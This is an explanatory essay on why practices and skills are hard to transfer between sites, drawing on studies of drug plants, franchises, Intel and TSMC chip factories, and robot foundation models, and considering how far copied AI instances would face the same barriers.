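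It would still have to test that guess. AstraZeneca's vaccine takes about six days to grow in the production tank, and an AI can't shorten that by thinking faster. It could run dozens of small tanks at once, but Chattaway warns that small experiments often miss problems that appear at full size. At Emergent, neither the original recipe nor perfect recall of how another plant used it would have shown where the virus was getting in.

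How much proof a company needs depends partly on the rules, and Myozyme's history suggests that regulators can demand more than turns out to be necessary. Better knowledge could reduce the proof required, since Q5E allows a company to rely on laboratory tests when it understands which differences matter. But if doubt remains about how patients will respond, someone has to treat patients and wait for the results. An AI that ignored regulators could sell the drug at once, but it would not know whether the drug worked.

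### Common templates and statistical models

Companies have begun to standardise the parts of transfer that depend on communication. *Defining a Generic Technology Transfer Process* (Moore, Chinchilla-Olszar and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes staff from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Lilly, found that each organisation handles transfers differently, which makes it easier for important information to go missing. The paper proposes a common sequence that any company can build on. Nogal has helped create a gap-analysis template that makes every plant check the same things. Such templates should catch more induced and hidden changes, but only in features that someone has thought to list.

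Models can help engineers find differences that are not on any list. Engineers build a small tank that imitates a full-sized one, then compare the two using principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few combined scores. This can reveal a batch whose cell growth and oxygen use are each normal but unusual in combination, which separate tests would miss. Nogal argues that this kind of evidence supports monitoring every batch instead of relying on a minimum number of validation batches. The analysis doesn't identify the cause, so engineers still have to find out whether the pump, the nutrients or something else is responsible.

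## Why do good practices spread slowly inside one company?

Good practices spread slowly even between units of the same company, including practices that involve no living cells and need no regulator's approval. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) reports that one unit often performs twice as well as a comparable unit in the same company, and can perform up to ten times as well. If half of a company's units perform half as well as the rest, raising them to the same level would increase total output by a third. Yet General Motors struggled to transfer manufacturing practices between its divisions, and IBM had little success spreading its improved logistics.

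Managers usually blame motivation, saying that units protect their territory, resent advice or prefer their own inventions. If the managers are right, AI copies should spread good practices much better than people do, because identical copies have no obvious reason to be jealous of one another. Szulanski tested whether motivation was the main obstacle.

### A survey of 122 transfers

Stickiness is the difficulty of moving a practice from one part of an organisation to another. Szulanski studied it in 122 transfers of 38 practices at eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices included software development procedures and a method of calculating costs. Szulanski excluded anything that one person could do alone. For each transfer, Szulanski sent one questionnaire to the unit that already had the practice (the source), one to the unit adopting it (the recipient)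 and one to a third party. Respondents returned 271 questionnaires.

Szulanski divided a transfer into four stages. Initiation includes everything up to the decision to go ahead, such as noticing a problem and finding a unit that has solved it. During implementation, the two units exchange information and often adjust the practice to suit the recipient. Ramp-up starts on the first day of use, when the recipient deals with unexpected problems. Integration starts once the results are satisfactory, and the practice gradually becomes routine. Respondents rated the difficulties at each stage, and also reported delays, overspending and disappointment with the result.

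They also answered questions about nine possible barriers. The table gives the weight of each barrier in predicting difficulty.

| Possible barrier | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of absorptive capacity | The recipient knows too little to recognise, understand and use the new knowledge | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Nobody is sure which features of the practice make it succeed | 0.34 |
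| Arduous relationship | The two units find it hard to communicate and work together | 0.33 |
| Unmotivated recipient | The recipient sees little benefit in the transfer | 0.18 |
| Barren context | The company's structure and culture discourage transfers | 0.10 |
| Unproven knowledge | There is little evidence that the practice helps | 0.09 |
| Unreliable source | The recipient doubts the source's expertise or honesty | 0.09 |
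| Unmotivated source | The source sees little benefit in helping | 0.05 |
| Lack of retentive capacity | The recipient is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The weights come from a method called canonical correlation. Let x_i be the score for each barrier and y_j the score for each kind of difficulty, all converted to a common scale. The method finds the weights a_i and b_j that maximize the correlation between the totals Σ a_i x_i and Σ b_j y_j. The maximum here was 0.87. A barrier with a large weight adds a lot to the predicted difficulty when the other barriers stay the same.

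The three largest weights all concern knowledge or the means of acquiring it, and the weights for both kinds of motivation are much smaller. Szulanski concludes that units often fail to learn from each other because they don't know how to, and that incentives alone will not help much. The negative weight means that units with better retentive capacity had more trouble. Szulanski suggests that these units were also good at holding on to their old routines, which they had to unlearn first.

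### How far to trust the weights

The choice of companies may have made motivation look less important than it is. Szulanski selected companies that already made sharing good practices a priority, so motivation probably varied less among them than elsewhere. The sample also contained few abandoned transfers, and an unwilling unit can prevent a transfer from starting. Szulanski asked the companies to prefer transfers that had been difficult, so the study cannot show how often transfers go smoothly.

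All the data are opinions, and the same people rated both the barriers and the difficulties. Some of the questions also overlap. One question about causal ambiguity was whether people knew why a given action led to a given outcome, while one measure of difficulty was whether the source could easily explain its superior results. Anyone who answered no to the first would probably answer no to the second, which would raise the correlation even if causal ambiguity didn't cause the difficulty.

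The main analysis used only 87 questionnaires, mostly because many respondents had skipped questions about delays, costs and satisfaction. When Szulanski left those questions out and analysed 142 questionnaires, the same three barriers had the largest weights. The smaller weights changed, so the order of the other barriers means little.

Later research gives clearer evidence that knowledge matters than that motivation does not. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes work in which Szulanski examined the stages of transfer separately. Absorptive capacity was the best predictor of difficulty during implementation, but motivation and the source's perceived reliability were significant barriers in the first three stages. A keen recipient could even make ramp-up harder by dismissing outside help or making unnecessary changes. *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational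 Practices*, by Jensen and Szulanski, also found that cross-border transfers were more difficult where units had adapted the practice. *Meta-analytic comparison on the influencing factors of knowledge transfer*, which combines 69 studies from different cultures, finds that ambiguity, close ties, trust and a shared way of thinking all affect transfer. *Knowledge transfer as a dynamic capability* (2025) combines 28 studies and finds that knowledge transfer goes together with absorptive capacity and organisational learning.

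### Facts that nobody knew to send

Moving knowledge also costs money. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of information as the extra expense of getting it to a given place in a form that someone there can use. It cites the economist David Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, in which passing on know-how took between 2% and 59% of the total project cost, and 19% on average. These figures exclude the knowledge contained in equipment, blueprints and technical specifications.

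Practices are hard to transfer partly because some of the knowledge is tacit, and partly because some recipients lack the background to understand what they receive. Copying an AI would avoid much of both problems. But von Hippel describes another cause that copying would affect less, which is that people can't tell in advance which facts will matter. For example, a scientist trying to copy a gravitational wave detector might fail because the original builder forgot to mention that a technician always weighed down the glued parts with a physics journal.

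Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre followed the diagnosis of 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive from the factory. They would watch a machine fail, run tests, take the results back to the laboratory and often find they needed to return for more. Work on a fault moved between the two places about twice on average, and as many as seven times. No single fact was very hard to send, but the designers could not identify the right facts without working on the problem at the factory.

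An AI instance at the factory and another in the laboratory could avoid the drive. The first could send everything its cameras recorded, and the second would understand it as well as if it had been there. They would still need to run the machine until it failed, and someone would have to install another sensor if the existing ones missed the cause.

### Lessons that stopped at the owner's last shop

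In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple used weekly data to follow 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores were all franchises of one corporation but had ten different owners. The cost of making each pizza fell as the stores gained experience. Stores also benefited from the experience of others with the same owner, but there was no sign that they learned from stores with different owners.

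This fits Szulanski's finding about relationships, since managers who work for the same owner have more reason to talk. It also suggests that AI copies with different owners might not share what they learn after copying. Two competing hospitals might buy identical software, with the same copied skill, and still refuse to pool what it learns from their patients.

The stores also quickly lost what they had learned. If staff turnover was the cause, AI copies would have forgotten less. But if the lessons went out of date because menus, equipment or customers changed, a perfect memory would not have prevented this.

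### When the source and the recipient are the same AI

Szulanski studied people, so applying his results to AI is an inference. If one AI instance developed a good practice at one site and an identical instance had to use it at another, some of the nine barriers would almost disappear, while others would remain in a different form.

**Absorptive capacity.** The copy has the same skills and background knowledge as its source, so it can understand anything the source can, which mostly removes the largest barrier. But three of Szulanski's nine questions about absorptive capacity were about the recipient's organisation, including whether people had clear roles and whether everyone knew who could help with problems. A copy sent to an unfamiliar factory would still have to learn whom to ask when a valve jams.

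Szulanski notes that causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why a practice succeeds or fails, can come from the practice itself or from poorly understood features of the new setting. Copying an AI instance avoids part of the first problem, because the copy can use a practice that nobody can explain. It doesn't solve the second, because if the practice fails at the new site, the copy has no more information than its source about which difference caused the failure.

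Good reasoning can shorten the search. Suppose two factories differ in 16 ways, and only one difference ruins the product. If engineers can undo any of the differences, each trial can rule out half of the remaining possible causes, so they need four trials. At six days each, the time AstraZeneca's vaccine takes to grow, the search lasts 24 days. If two differences together cause the harm, there are 120 possible pairs, and finding the right one takes at least seven trials in the worst case, or 42 days if they run one after another. An AI that understood the process well could start with fewer possible causes, and several tanks could run trials at once. Instances elsewhere could help only if they could reproduce the conditions that caused the failure.

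**An arduous relationship.** Two identical instances would have no strained relationship unless their owners kept them apart, because they use the same concepts and file formats and either can send the other its full records. The copy's relationship with the people at the new site would matter instead. If they distrust it, they may not tell it what they know, such as that the second machine always runs hot.

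**Motivation.** An AI copy has no pride in a rival method and no fear of losing status, provided nobody has trained or instructed the instances to compete. Local staff may still be slow to adopt a new practice, especially if they expect the AI to replace them. A site run entirely by AI would not have this problem.

**Reliability of the source.** An AI instance receiving a copied skill would know exactly how capable its source was, but it would also share the source's blind spots, so its agreement would be poor evidence that the source was right. A sceptical human might ask a question that neither instance would think of.

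**Unproven knowledge.** A complete record would show the recipient everything the practice had achieved at the first site, but the recipient would still need to verify that it works at their own.

A barren context would be less of an obstacle for AI instances, which would not need permission to travel or lose status by admitting a problem. They would still need comparable measurements to tell which site had the better practice. If one hospital counts sepsis cases from billing codes and another from laboratory results, two copies that cooperate fully could still choose the wrong hospital to imitate.

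**Retentive capacity.** An AI can store a new procedure permanently and delete the old one, so it doesn't have to slip back into old habits as people do. But a careless replacement could delete something the site depended on, such as a note about its unusual wiring. The staff and equipment around the AI might also still be set up for the old procedure.

The weights can't be used to calculate how much difficulty would be left, because they aren't separate shares of the problem and the barriers are correlated with one another. The combined measure of difficulty also gives a weight of only 0.07 to the ramp-up stage, when unforeseen differences between sites often come to light. Trouble during ramp-up wasn't necessarily rare, since it often accompanied trouble during implementation, but its low weight makes the results a poor guide to the problems that copies would be most likely to face.

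### One surgeon in two hospitals

A surgeon who operates in two hospitals is about as close as people come to this situation. The surgeon brings the same training and tacit knowledge to both, without having to explain anything to anyone. *Single- Versus Multicenter Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes* examined 543,403 heart bypass operations in the United States between 2011 and 2014. Of the 2,676 surgeons, 668 worked at more than one hospital. These surgeons' patients died at 1.01 times the rate expected from the patients' condition at the hospital where the surgeon operated most, and at 1.17 times the expected rate at the surgeon's other hospital.

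*Mitral valve repair in the United States* (Bilfinger, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for another heart operation. The odds of death or a major complication were 27% higher at a surgeon's secondary hospital. After the researchers adjusted for how many operations surgeons and hospitals performed, the difference shrank to 13%, which could be due to chance.

Neither study shows what caused the gap. Patients at the second hospital may have been sicker in ways the records didn't show, or its staff may have had less experience of heart surgery with any surgeon. Surgeons also spend less time at their second hospital and have fewer chances to get used to its team and equipment. An AI could avoid this problem because a separate instance could work at each hospital full-time. It could get to know both hospitals equally well, but the nurses at the second would get no more practice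 unless more patients came.

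## Is it better to copy exactly or to adapt to the new place?

Several studies of franchises and chip factories suggest that people often adapt a practice to local conditions too early. If so, copied skills may fail because of differences between sites less often than the experience of drug plants suggests. AI instances would also have an advantage over people, who find it hard to copy a practice without changing it.

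### What to copy when nobody knows what matters

In *Replication as Strategy*, Winter and Szulanski (2001) examined companies that grow by opening many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. They argue that such a company should experiment until it has a business that works, then stop experimenting and reproduce it on a large scale.

The template is the working example that a company copies, such as one successful restaurant. Winter and Szulanski call the features worth copying the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied information as an economic good. The core includes knowledge of where the business will work as well as how to run it. Bengtsson and Lindkvist describe this kind of resource as one a firm can use repeatedly without it losing value, which is also true of a file of weights.

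*Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) explains that nobody can list the contents of the core in advance. A restaurant owner might credit the menu when customers come for the parking. Copying everything takes the core along with the irrelevant features, so it is safer for someone who can't tell them apart.

A simple model shows the risk of making changes without that knowledge. Suppose a practice has k indispensable features among a much larger number, and the recipient changes a share q of all the features at random. The chance that every indispensable feature survives is about

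(1 − q)^k.

If ten features of a practice are indispensable, changing a tenth of the practice at random leaves all ten intact only 35% of the time. Changing three tenths leaves them all intact less than 3% of the time. A recipient who partly understands the practice will do better, and some changes will be improvements.

Exact copying also makes failures easier to diagnose. If a faithful copy fails, the cause must be something about the new site or an accidental difference in the copy. If the recipient has also made twenty deliberate changes, any of those could be the cause too. The drawback, as D'Adderio (2014) points out, is that the recipient has to postpone improvements and put up with a poor local fit in the meantime.

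### Franchises that changed the plan

Jensen and Szulanski (2004) found that adaptation made cross-border transfers harder, but their study adds less evidence than it seems to. It covers 122 transfers, the same number as Szulanski's 1996 survey, so it is probably a second analysis of the same data. Managers may also have adapted practices because the transfers were already going badly.

Studies of franchises provide more direct tests. A franchise company sells other people the right to open outlets under its name and use its methods. *Adaptation of Know-how for Cross-border Transfer* (Szulanski, Jensen and Lee, 2003) followed the transfer of franchising methods from the United States to Israel over five years. In a 2006 paper on franchising abroad, Szulanski and Jensen reported that growth nearly stalled when the local owner adapted the methods in advance, and became very fast when the owner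 kept closely to the original. However, an owner who switches to copying after some slow years has also had those years to learn the business, so copying may not account for all of the faster growth.

Jensen later compared 23 countries where Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of packing and posting shops, had sold the right to build a national network. Each buyer received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. According to BYU's *When innovation hurts*, following another tenth of the plan was associated with 20 more shops over eight years. The Austrian buyer thought the market was too different for the American plan and recruited more highly educated shop owners who could innovate. These owners wanted higher returns than the business could provide, and growth slowed. The Canadian buyer also had doubts but copied the plan exactly for four years before changing anything, and built the chain's second-largest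 network.

Buyers followed about half the steps on average and still opened shops, so most of the steps cannot have been essential. The study estimates that buyers who followed the whole plan would open 163 more shops than those who followed an average share of it. At 20 shops per tenth of the plan, the missing half would add only about 100, so the estimate of 163 depends on the benefit growing as buyers follow more of the plan. Well-organised buyers may also have been better at both following plans and opening shops. After eight years the advantage of copying faded, and catering to the local market became more important.

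Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, asked whether outlets were more likely to survive if they kept to the template. The data, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, covered nearly 2,500 American outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. The researchers used each outlet's revenue by type of product or service to see how far it had moved away from the standard business. Outlets that moved further away were more likely to close. But only 111 closed, and a struggling shop might try selling unusual things because the usual ones aren't selling.

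*Template use and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (2007), also by Jensen and Szulanski, avoids some of these problems by following one company, Rank Xerox, through three successive transfers in 15 European countries over eight years. The company's use of templates changed between transfers, which the study uses to examine their effect, and the results also favour templates.

One small group of collaborators did all of this research. The American franchise in the survival study sold business services, office supplies and photocopying, so it may well have been Mail Boxes Etc. again. There is fairly good evidence that shop owners change too much too soon, but two hospitals or two drug plants can differ much more than a parcel shop in Toronto differs from one in Chicago.

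### Copy Exactly!

Intel applied the same idea to a far more delicate process. It once had about six large chip factories that were supposed to run the same technology but used different equipment and recipes. In his talk *Copy Exactly*, former Intel chairman Barrett (2009) recalls that moving a product between them was "next to impossible". Barrett, who was running manufacturing at the time, told 21 senior managers that every factory would look the same from then on. When one asked whether they could vote on it, he agreed but gave himself 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

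Under Intel's Copy Exactly! method, factories have the same recipe, equipment, air conditioning, floor tiles and paint. Even the paint could matter, because it gives off vapours and traces of the wrong chemical can spoil a chip. The rules also bar suppliers from modifying a part once Intel has approved it, and require a yearly audit of the specification, according to WikiChip.

Small differences between factories matter in chip-making because each chip goes through so many steps. Suppose there are 500, and each ruins one chip in a thousand. The yield, or share of chips that work, is then 0.999^500, or 61%. If small differences at a new factory raise the losses to two in a thousand at each step, the yield falls to 37%. Engineers would have trouble finding the cause because each step would still work 99.8% of the time.

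Gasser (1998) reports in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* that engineers' uncontrolled innovations limited Intel's output of an older generation of chips while the process moved from development into production. Output during this stage was better in three later generations, when the factories copied what the development plant had learned. Gasser worked for Intel, and equipment also improved between generations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from copying.

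The main drawback is that engineers lose the freedom to tune their own factory, which Barrett admits "drives a lot of our people nuts". A factory that could do slightly better with a different setting has to use the common one. Intel allows changes, but only through a formal system. Fong's MIT thesis, *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces*, follows one proposed change to the furnaces through that system.

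A company run by AI instances could adopt Intel's method without a fight over managers' authority. The instances would follow all 335 steps of a plan if their instructions required it, and could log any change so they could undo it later. But they could not make two buildings identical, and the method depends on identical buildings as much as on obedient staff.

### From Taiwan to Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and Nvidia, has had to move its manufacturing process between countries. Its earlier American factory, WaferTech, opened in Washington State in the 1990s and took four years to reach normal operation. Even then, its profit margins on identical products were 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan, according to chip analysts Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*.

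TSMC decided in 2020 to build in Phoenix, Arizona. The table compares the schedule in TSMC (2022) with the delays reported in Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024) and the status in December 2026 reported in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Arizona factory | Production planned in 2022 | Date after delays | Position in December 2026 |
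|---|---|---|---|
| First (4-nanometre process) | 2024 | 2025 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| Second (3-nanometre process) | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Production due in the second half of 2027 |

The first factory therefore started about when TSMC had originally planned, despite the announced delay. The second is at least a year late, although TSMC has brought its date forward from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was finished in 2025, but TSMC still has to install the equipment and get it to produce good chips consistently, and customers have to test their own designs on the new line.

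The copied process worked well almost at once. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American division said that the yield at its first Arizona factory was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons not to credit Arizona with better manufacturing. First, TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for more than two years. Second, the Arizona factory was making mostly small chips of around 100 square millimetres, while a factory in Taiwan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 800 square millimetres.

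Size matters because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre on average, a chip of area A escapes them all with probability

Y = e^(−AD).

A production line with one defect for every ten square centimetres yields 90% for chips of 100 square millimetres and 45% for chips of 800. At that defect rate, Arizona's four-point lead would appear if the chips in the Taiwanese comparison were only about 45% larger. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes the yields as comparable, which is probably the fairest reading and is still a remarkable result for such a sensitive process.

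Most of the trouble came from the conditions around the manufacturing process. TSMC couldn't find enough skilled people to install its equipment, and American permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones. The company says it can get anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan, but most of its raw material suppliers have no plant in Arizona. It also runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on another company, Linde, in Phoenix. A failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the factory and ruined several million dollars' worth of chips. The factory's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though TSMC has not said how much of the drop the accident caused.

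TSMC has since become faster at building in Arizona. TrendForce reports that construction time has dropped from about three years for the first factory to between one and a half and two years, as the company and its contractors got used to local rules. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was contributing to profits by July 2026. In the formula L + na, the extra work at each site (a) was large even with a nearly perfect copy of the process, but later factories on the same site needed less of it.

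### A template that keeps changing

The furniture chain IKEA has kept changing its template as it has expanded around the world. Foss and Anna Jonsson, a researcher who specialises in the company, found that it experiments and copies at the same time. IKEA encourages employees to question proven solutions, and it has internal units that spread what stores learn. Foss and Jonsson conclude that even the core of the template keeps changing, so a company that copied a fixed version would fall behind.

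IKEA is a single successful company, and nobody can observe how it would have done if it had never changed its template. It also collects what its stores discover and changes the common template, rather than letting each store do as it likes. AI instances could spread such discoveries faster than people can, but if the template kept changing, they would have less time to see whether each change had worked.

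Some places are so different that copying makes little sense. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott (2015), in *Redesigning routines for replication*, argue that a company entering a completely new setting has to redesign its routines before it starts, but the redesign they studied failed. The failure shows that recognising the need for change is easier than knowing what to change, though one case doesn't show that redesign is hopeless.

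A company can also pass on the reasons behind a practice and let the new site work out the details. *Replicating Organizational Knowledge* (Baden-Fuller and Winter, 2005) compares this with copying a template and concludes that the better method depends on the circumstances. A company can pass on the reasons only if it knows them, and the original argument for copying everything was based on not knowing them.

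The advice to copy first also assumes that a bad start will do little harm. A parcel shop with the wrong products loses some money, but a hospital with the wrong alarm threshold may miss patients with sepsis. Sometimes a system can be copied exactly without that risk. Google's researchers did this in London by running their mammography system silently before adjusting its threshold. Because they had changed nothing else, they could see what needed adjusting.

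### Changing the site or broadening the skill

Intel made copying work by making its sites alike. The alternative is to make the skill general enough to cope with sites that differ. Suppose it takes s hours to make one site match the original closely enough for an exact copy to work. A general skill costs an extra G hours of training once, and then needs g hours of adjustment at each site. For n sites, the general skill takes less work when

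G + ng < ns, or n > G/(s − g).

If the extra training takes 100,000 hours, matching a site takes 30 and adjusting the general skill to a site takes 10, training the general skill takes less time overall above 5,000 sites. Below that, changing the sites takes less time. This helps explain why a company with six factories matches the paint, while a company that wants robots in millions of kitchens would rather train them on many kinds of dishwasher.

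Only someone who controls the sites can make them match. A warehouse owner can install the same shelves in every building and tell staff to keep the aisles clear. A hospital group can buy one type of mammography machine and agree on one definition of sepsis, but it can't choose which patients fall ill. Families control their kitchens, but few would rebuild one to suit a robot. More might buy a dishwasher with a standard rack. Even TSMC, which could specify almost everything inside its factory, depended on another company for gas.

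General skill works at a new site only if the AI can detect how the site differs and its training has prepared it for those differences. A robot can see that a rack has narrow slots, but it can't see which glasses a family washes by hand.

A robotaxi company cannot make Denver's roads match Phoenix's, so it needs software that can drive in both cities. It has some control over where that software has to work. Waymo chooses its cities, starts with part of each one and can keep its cars off flooded roads or freeways. In Winter and Szulanski's terms, it is using the part of the Arrow core that concerns where a business will work. But it cannot control every change on the roads it uses, such as when a road crew moves its cones.

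## Do robots trained on pooled data work in places they have never seen?

A company that wants robots in thousands of homes usually trains one large model on pooled recordings from many robots, tasks and buildings. Robots running such a model, called a robot foundation model, can already do simple chores in houses that were not in the training data, but they make too many mistakes to do them unattended.

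### Arms that stopped being identical

Google tried an early version of pooling with a row of robot arms. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran 6 to 14 arms at a time and recorded more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months. One arm working at the same pace would have needed 12 to 28 months.

The arms started with identical hardware, but their gripper fingers wore into different shapes, and their cameras stood in slightly different positions. A network trained on one arm could have learned a fixed rule for turning image positions into movements, which would have been wrong for the next arm. The shared network had to infer the relation from each image. Given a camera image and a possible movement, it estimated the probability that moving that way and closing the gripper would pick something up. The software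 scored 64 possible movements, sampled more around the best six, and after three rounds sent the best one to the arm. It did this two to five times a second, so the arm could correct an error caused by a worn finger or a shifted camera once it appeared in the next image.

The network that failed on Lee and colleagues' second arm had trained on data from only one arm. Google's experiment suggests that a model can become more robust if its training data includes many such differences between arms.

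### One model for many bodies

By 2023, laboratories were also pooling data from different kinds of robot. Their shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million recordings from 22 kinds. According to *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), its main purpose was to let one kind of robot benefit from another's data, but models trained on it still needed new data from each place where they would work.

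The American company Physical Intelligence added this collection to its own recordings to train π0.5, the model that did well after local training in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) started with a network already trained on images and text from the web, then trained it to predict a robot's next second of movement from its camera images, its joint positions and a written instruction.

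Robots differ in how many joints they have and how far each one moves. The researchers therefore wrote every movement as a list of numbers of the same length, with zeros in the places that a simpler robot doesn't use. They also rescaled each number a by the formula

a′ = 2(a − q₁)/(q₉₉ − q₁) − 1,

where q₁ and q₉₉ mark off the lowest and highest 1% of that number's values in the data set. An output of 0.5 then means three-quarters of the way through the usual range, whether the joint belongs to a small arm or a heavy one. One set of weights can hold different movements for different bodies because the input shows which body the model is driving, just as a view of the dishwasher rack can show which correction to use.

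The model makes each decision in two parts. If ℓ is the overall command, o is what the robot observes, s is the next step and a is the movement, then

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(s | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, s).

When the model is told to clean the kitchen, it first chooses a step, such as "pick up the plate", and then a movement to carry it out. Web pages can help it choose the step even though they contain no robot movements, and recordings from other robots can help it choose the movement.

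### Chores in unfamiliar homes

The robots in the π0.5 tests had two arms on a wheeled base. Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but these recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources such as other robots and the web. The company's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), shows how much some of those sources contributed. In each trial, the robot had to move one named object out of five to the right place in a kitchen it had never seen.

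| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without data from fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The laboratory data includes Open X-Embodiment. Leaving out the data from the fixed arms hurt performance the most. Those arms had a different body from the robots in the test, but they were light enough for staff to carry into many homes. Without that data, the robot chose the right unfamiliar object only 33% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The full model scored higher with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, but the two tests used different objects, and only the familiar ones included some that belonged in the sink, so the higher score doesn't show that novelty helped.

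Removing a source also leaves the model with less data, so the table doesn't show whether variety or volume made the difference. In another experiment, Black and colleagues isolated variety by training versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct examples for each version. Average performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a comparison model that had also trained in the test rooms.

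For these chores, data from about a hundred other places was nearly as useful as data from the place where the robot would work. In the formula L + na, pooling moved most of the training effort from *a*, the extra work at each site, into L. A model trained only in the test rooms, without the recordings from other robots or the web, did significantly worse.

These scores include partial credit. In the dishwashing test, a robot got one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for putting it in the sink, so a robot that picked up all four and dropped them on the floor would have scored 50%. The researchers also tested the robot in three real homes, with ten trials of each chore, and it did about as well there as in the mock rooms they used for most comparisons. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets. Sometimes its arm blocked its view of the spill it was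 supposed to wipe, or it opened and closed the same drawer several times.

### Folding shirts with another robot's experience

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model that learns from poor recordings as well as good ones. A model trained on both without knowing which is which learns something in between, so the researchers labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they ran the model, they asked for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained with the labels kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings, while models trained without labels sometimes got worse.

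Variety mattered here too. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks greatly reduced success at simple new tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm.

In the most striking test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings. Most of its folding data came from much smaller, lighter arms. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, with help from a second model that generated pictures of what each step should achieve. Ten experienced human operators, controlling the same large arms remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time. People using the small arms usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the large arms π0.7 used a vertical grip, which suited them better.

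The operators had never folded a shirt with those arms either, so the model was compared with their first attempts, and they might have improved quickly. The model had already been trained on recordings of the arms doing other jobs, and the task was also familiar, so only the combination was new. This helps explain why the result is so much better than in Hwang and colleagues' simulations, where a new gripper made one model fail almost every time.

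### One skill in 32 places

Lin, Hu and colleagues asked how many places a robot must learn from if it needs only one skill. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can carry between buildings without bringing a robot, and tested the trained networks more than 15,000 times on a real arm. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad.

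To test how the number of training objects affects performance, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 bottles or computer mice in a single room. They trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects and tested each network on eight other objects. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the researchers converted the total to a score between 0 and 1. Networks trained on eight objects scored above 0.8, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9. The researchers repeated the experiment with one object in 32 different places, and performance rose more slowly as they added places than it had as they added objects.

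Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In the experiment with different places, using all the demonstrations instead of half made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that a company should visit as many places as possible, use a different object in each, and record about 50 demonstrations in each place. They tested this approach on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the networks succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects.

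This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a skill widely, because it took only an afternoon to produce a towel-folding skill that usually works in a new building. But each network could do only one task, and every new object belonged to a category in its training data.

### Changing one thing at a time

A new kitchen differs from the old ones in many ways, so success or failure there reveals little about which differences matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) separated two of these differences, scene and object, in simulation. They had π0.5 practise picking things up and trained it on the results. Some versions practised with one object in more and more scenes, and others with more and more objects in one scene each.

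Each kind of variety helped most with new examples of the same kind. Practising in more scenes brought earlier gains in unfamiliar scenes, and practising with more objects brought larger gains with unfamiliar objects. Practising in even 16 scenes hardly helped with new objects, and only the versions trained with more objects improved on the original model in both tests.

The gains also depended on what the objects had in common. Practice with a spatula helped with a knife more than practice with a box did, presumably because knives and spatulas need a similar grip. With the best training method, practice on 144 combinations of object and scene raised overall success with unfamiliar objects by as much as 39 percentage points. But after training with the same method, the model picked up a wine bottle only 12% of the time, far less often than before.

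Lin, Hu and colleagues had found new places harder than new objects, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because the two groups varied different things. Lin and Hu's new objects were other bottles or other computer mice, which a robot can handle in much the same way, while their new places were real rooms with different lighting, backgrounds and clutter. Korniak and colleagues' scenes differed mainly in appearance, but their objects often needed a different grip. Whether a change is labelled "object" or "scene" is a poor guide to how hard it will be for the model.

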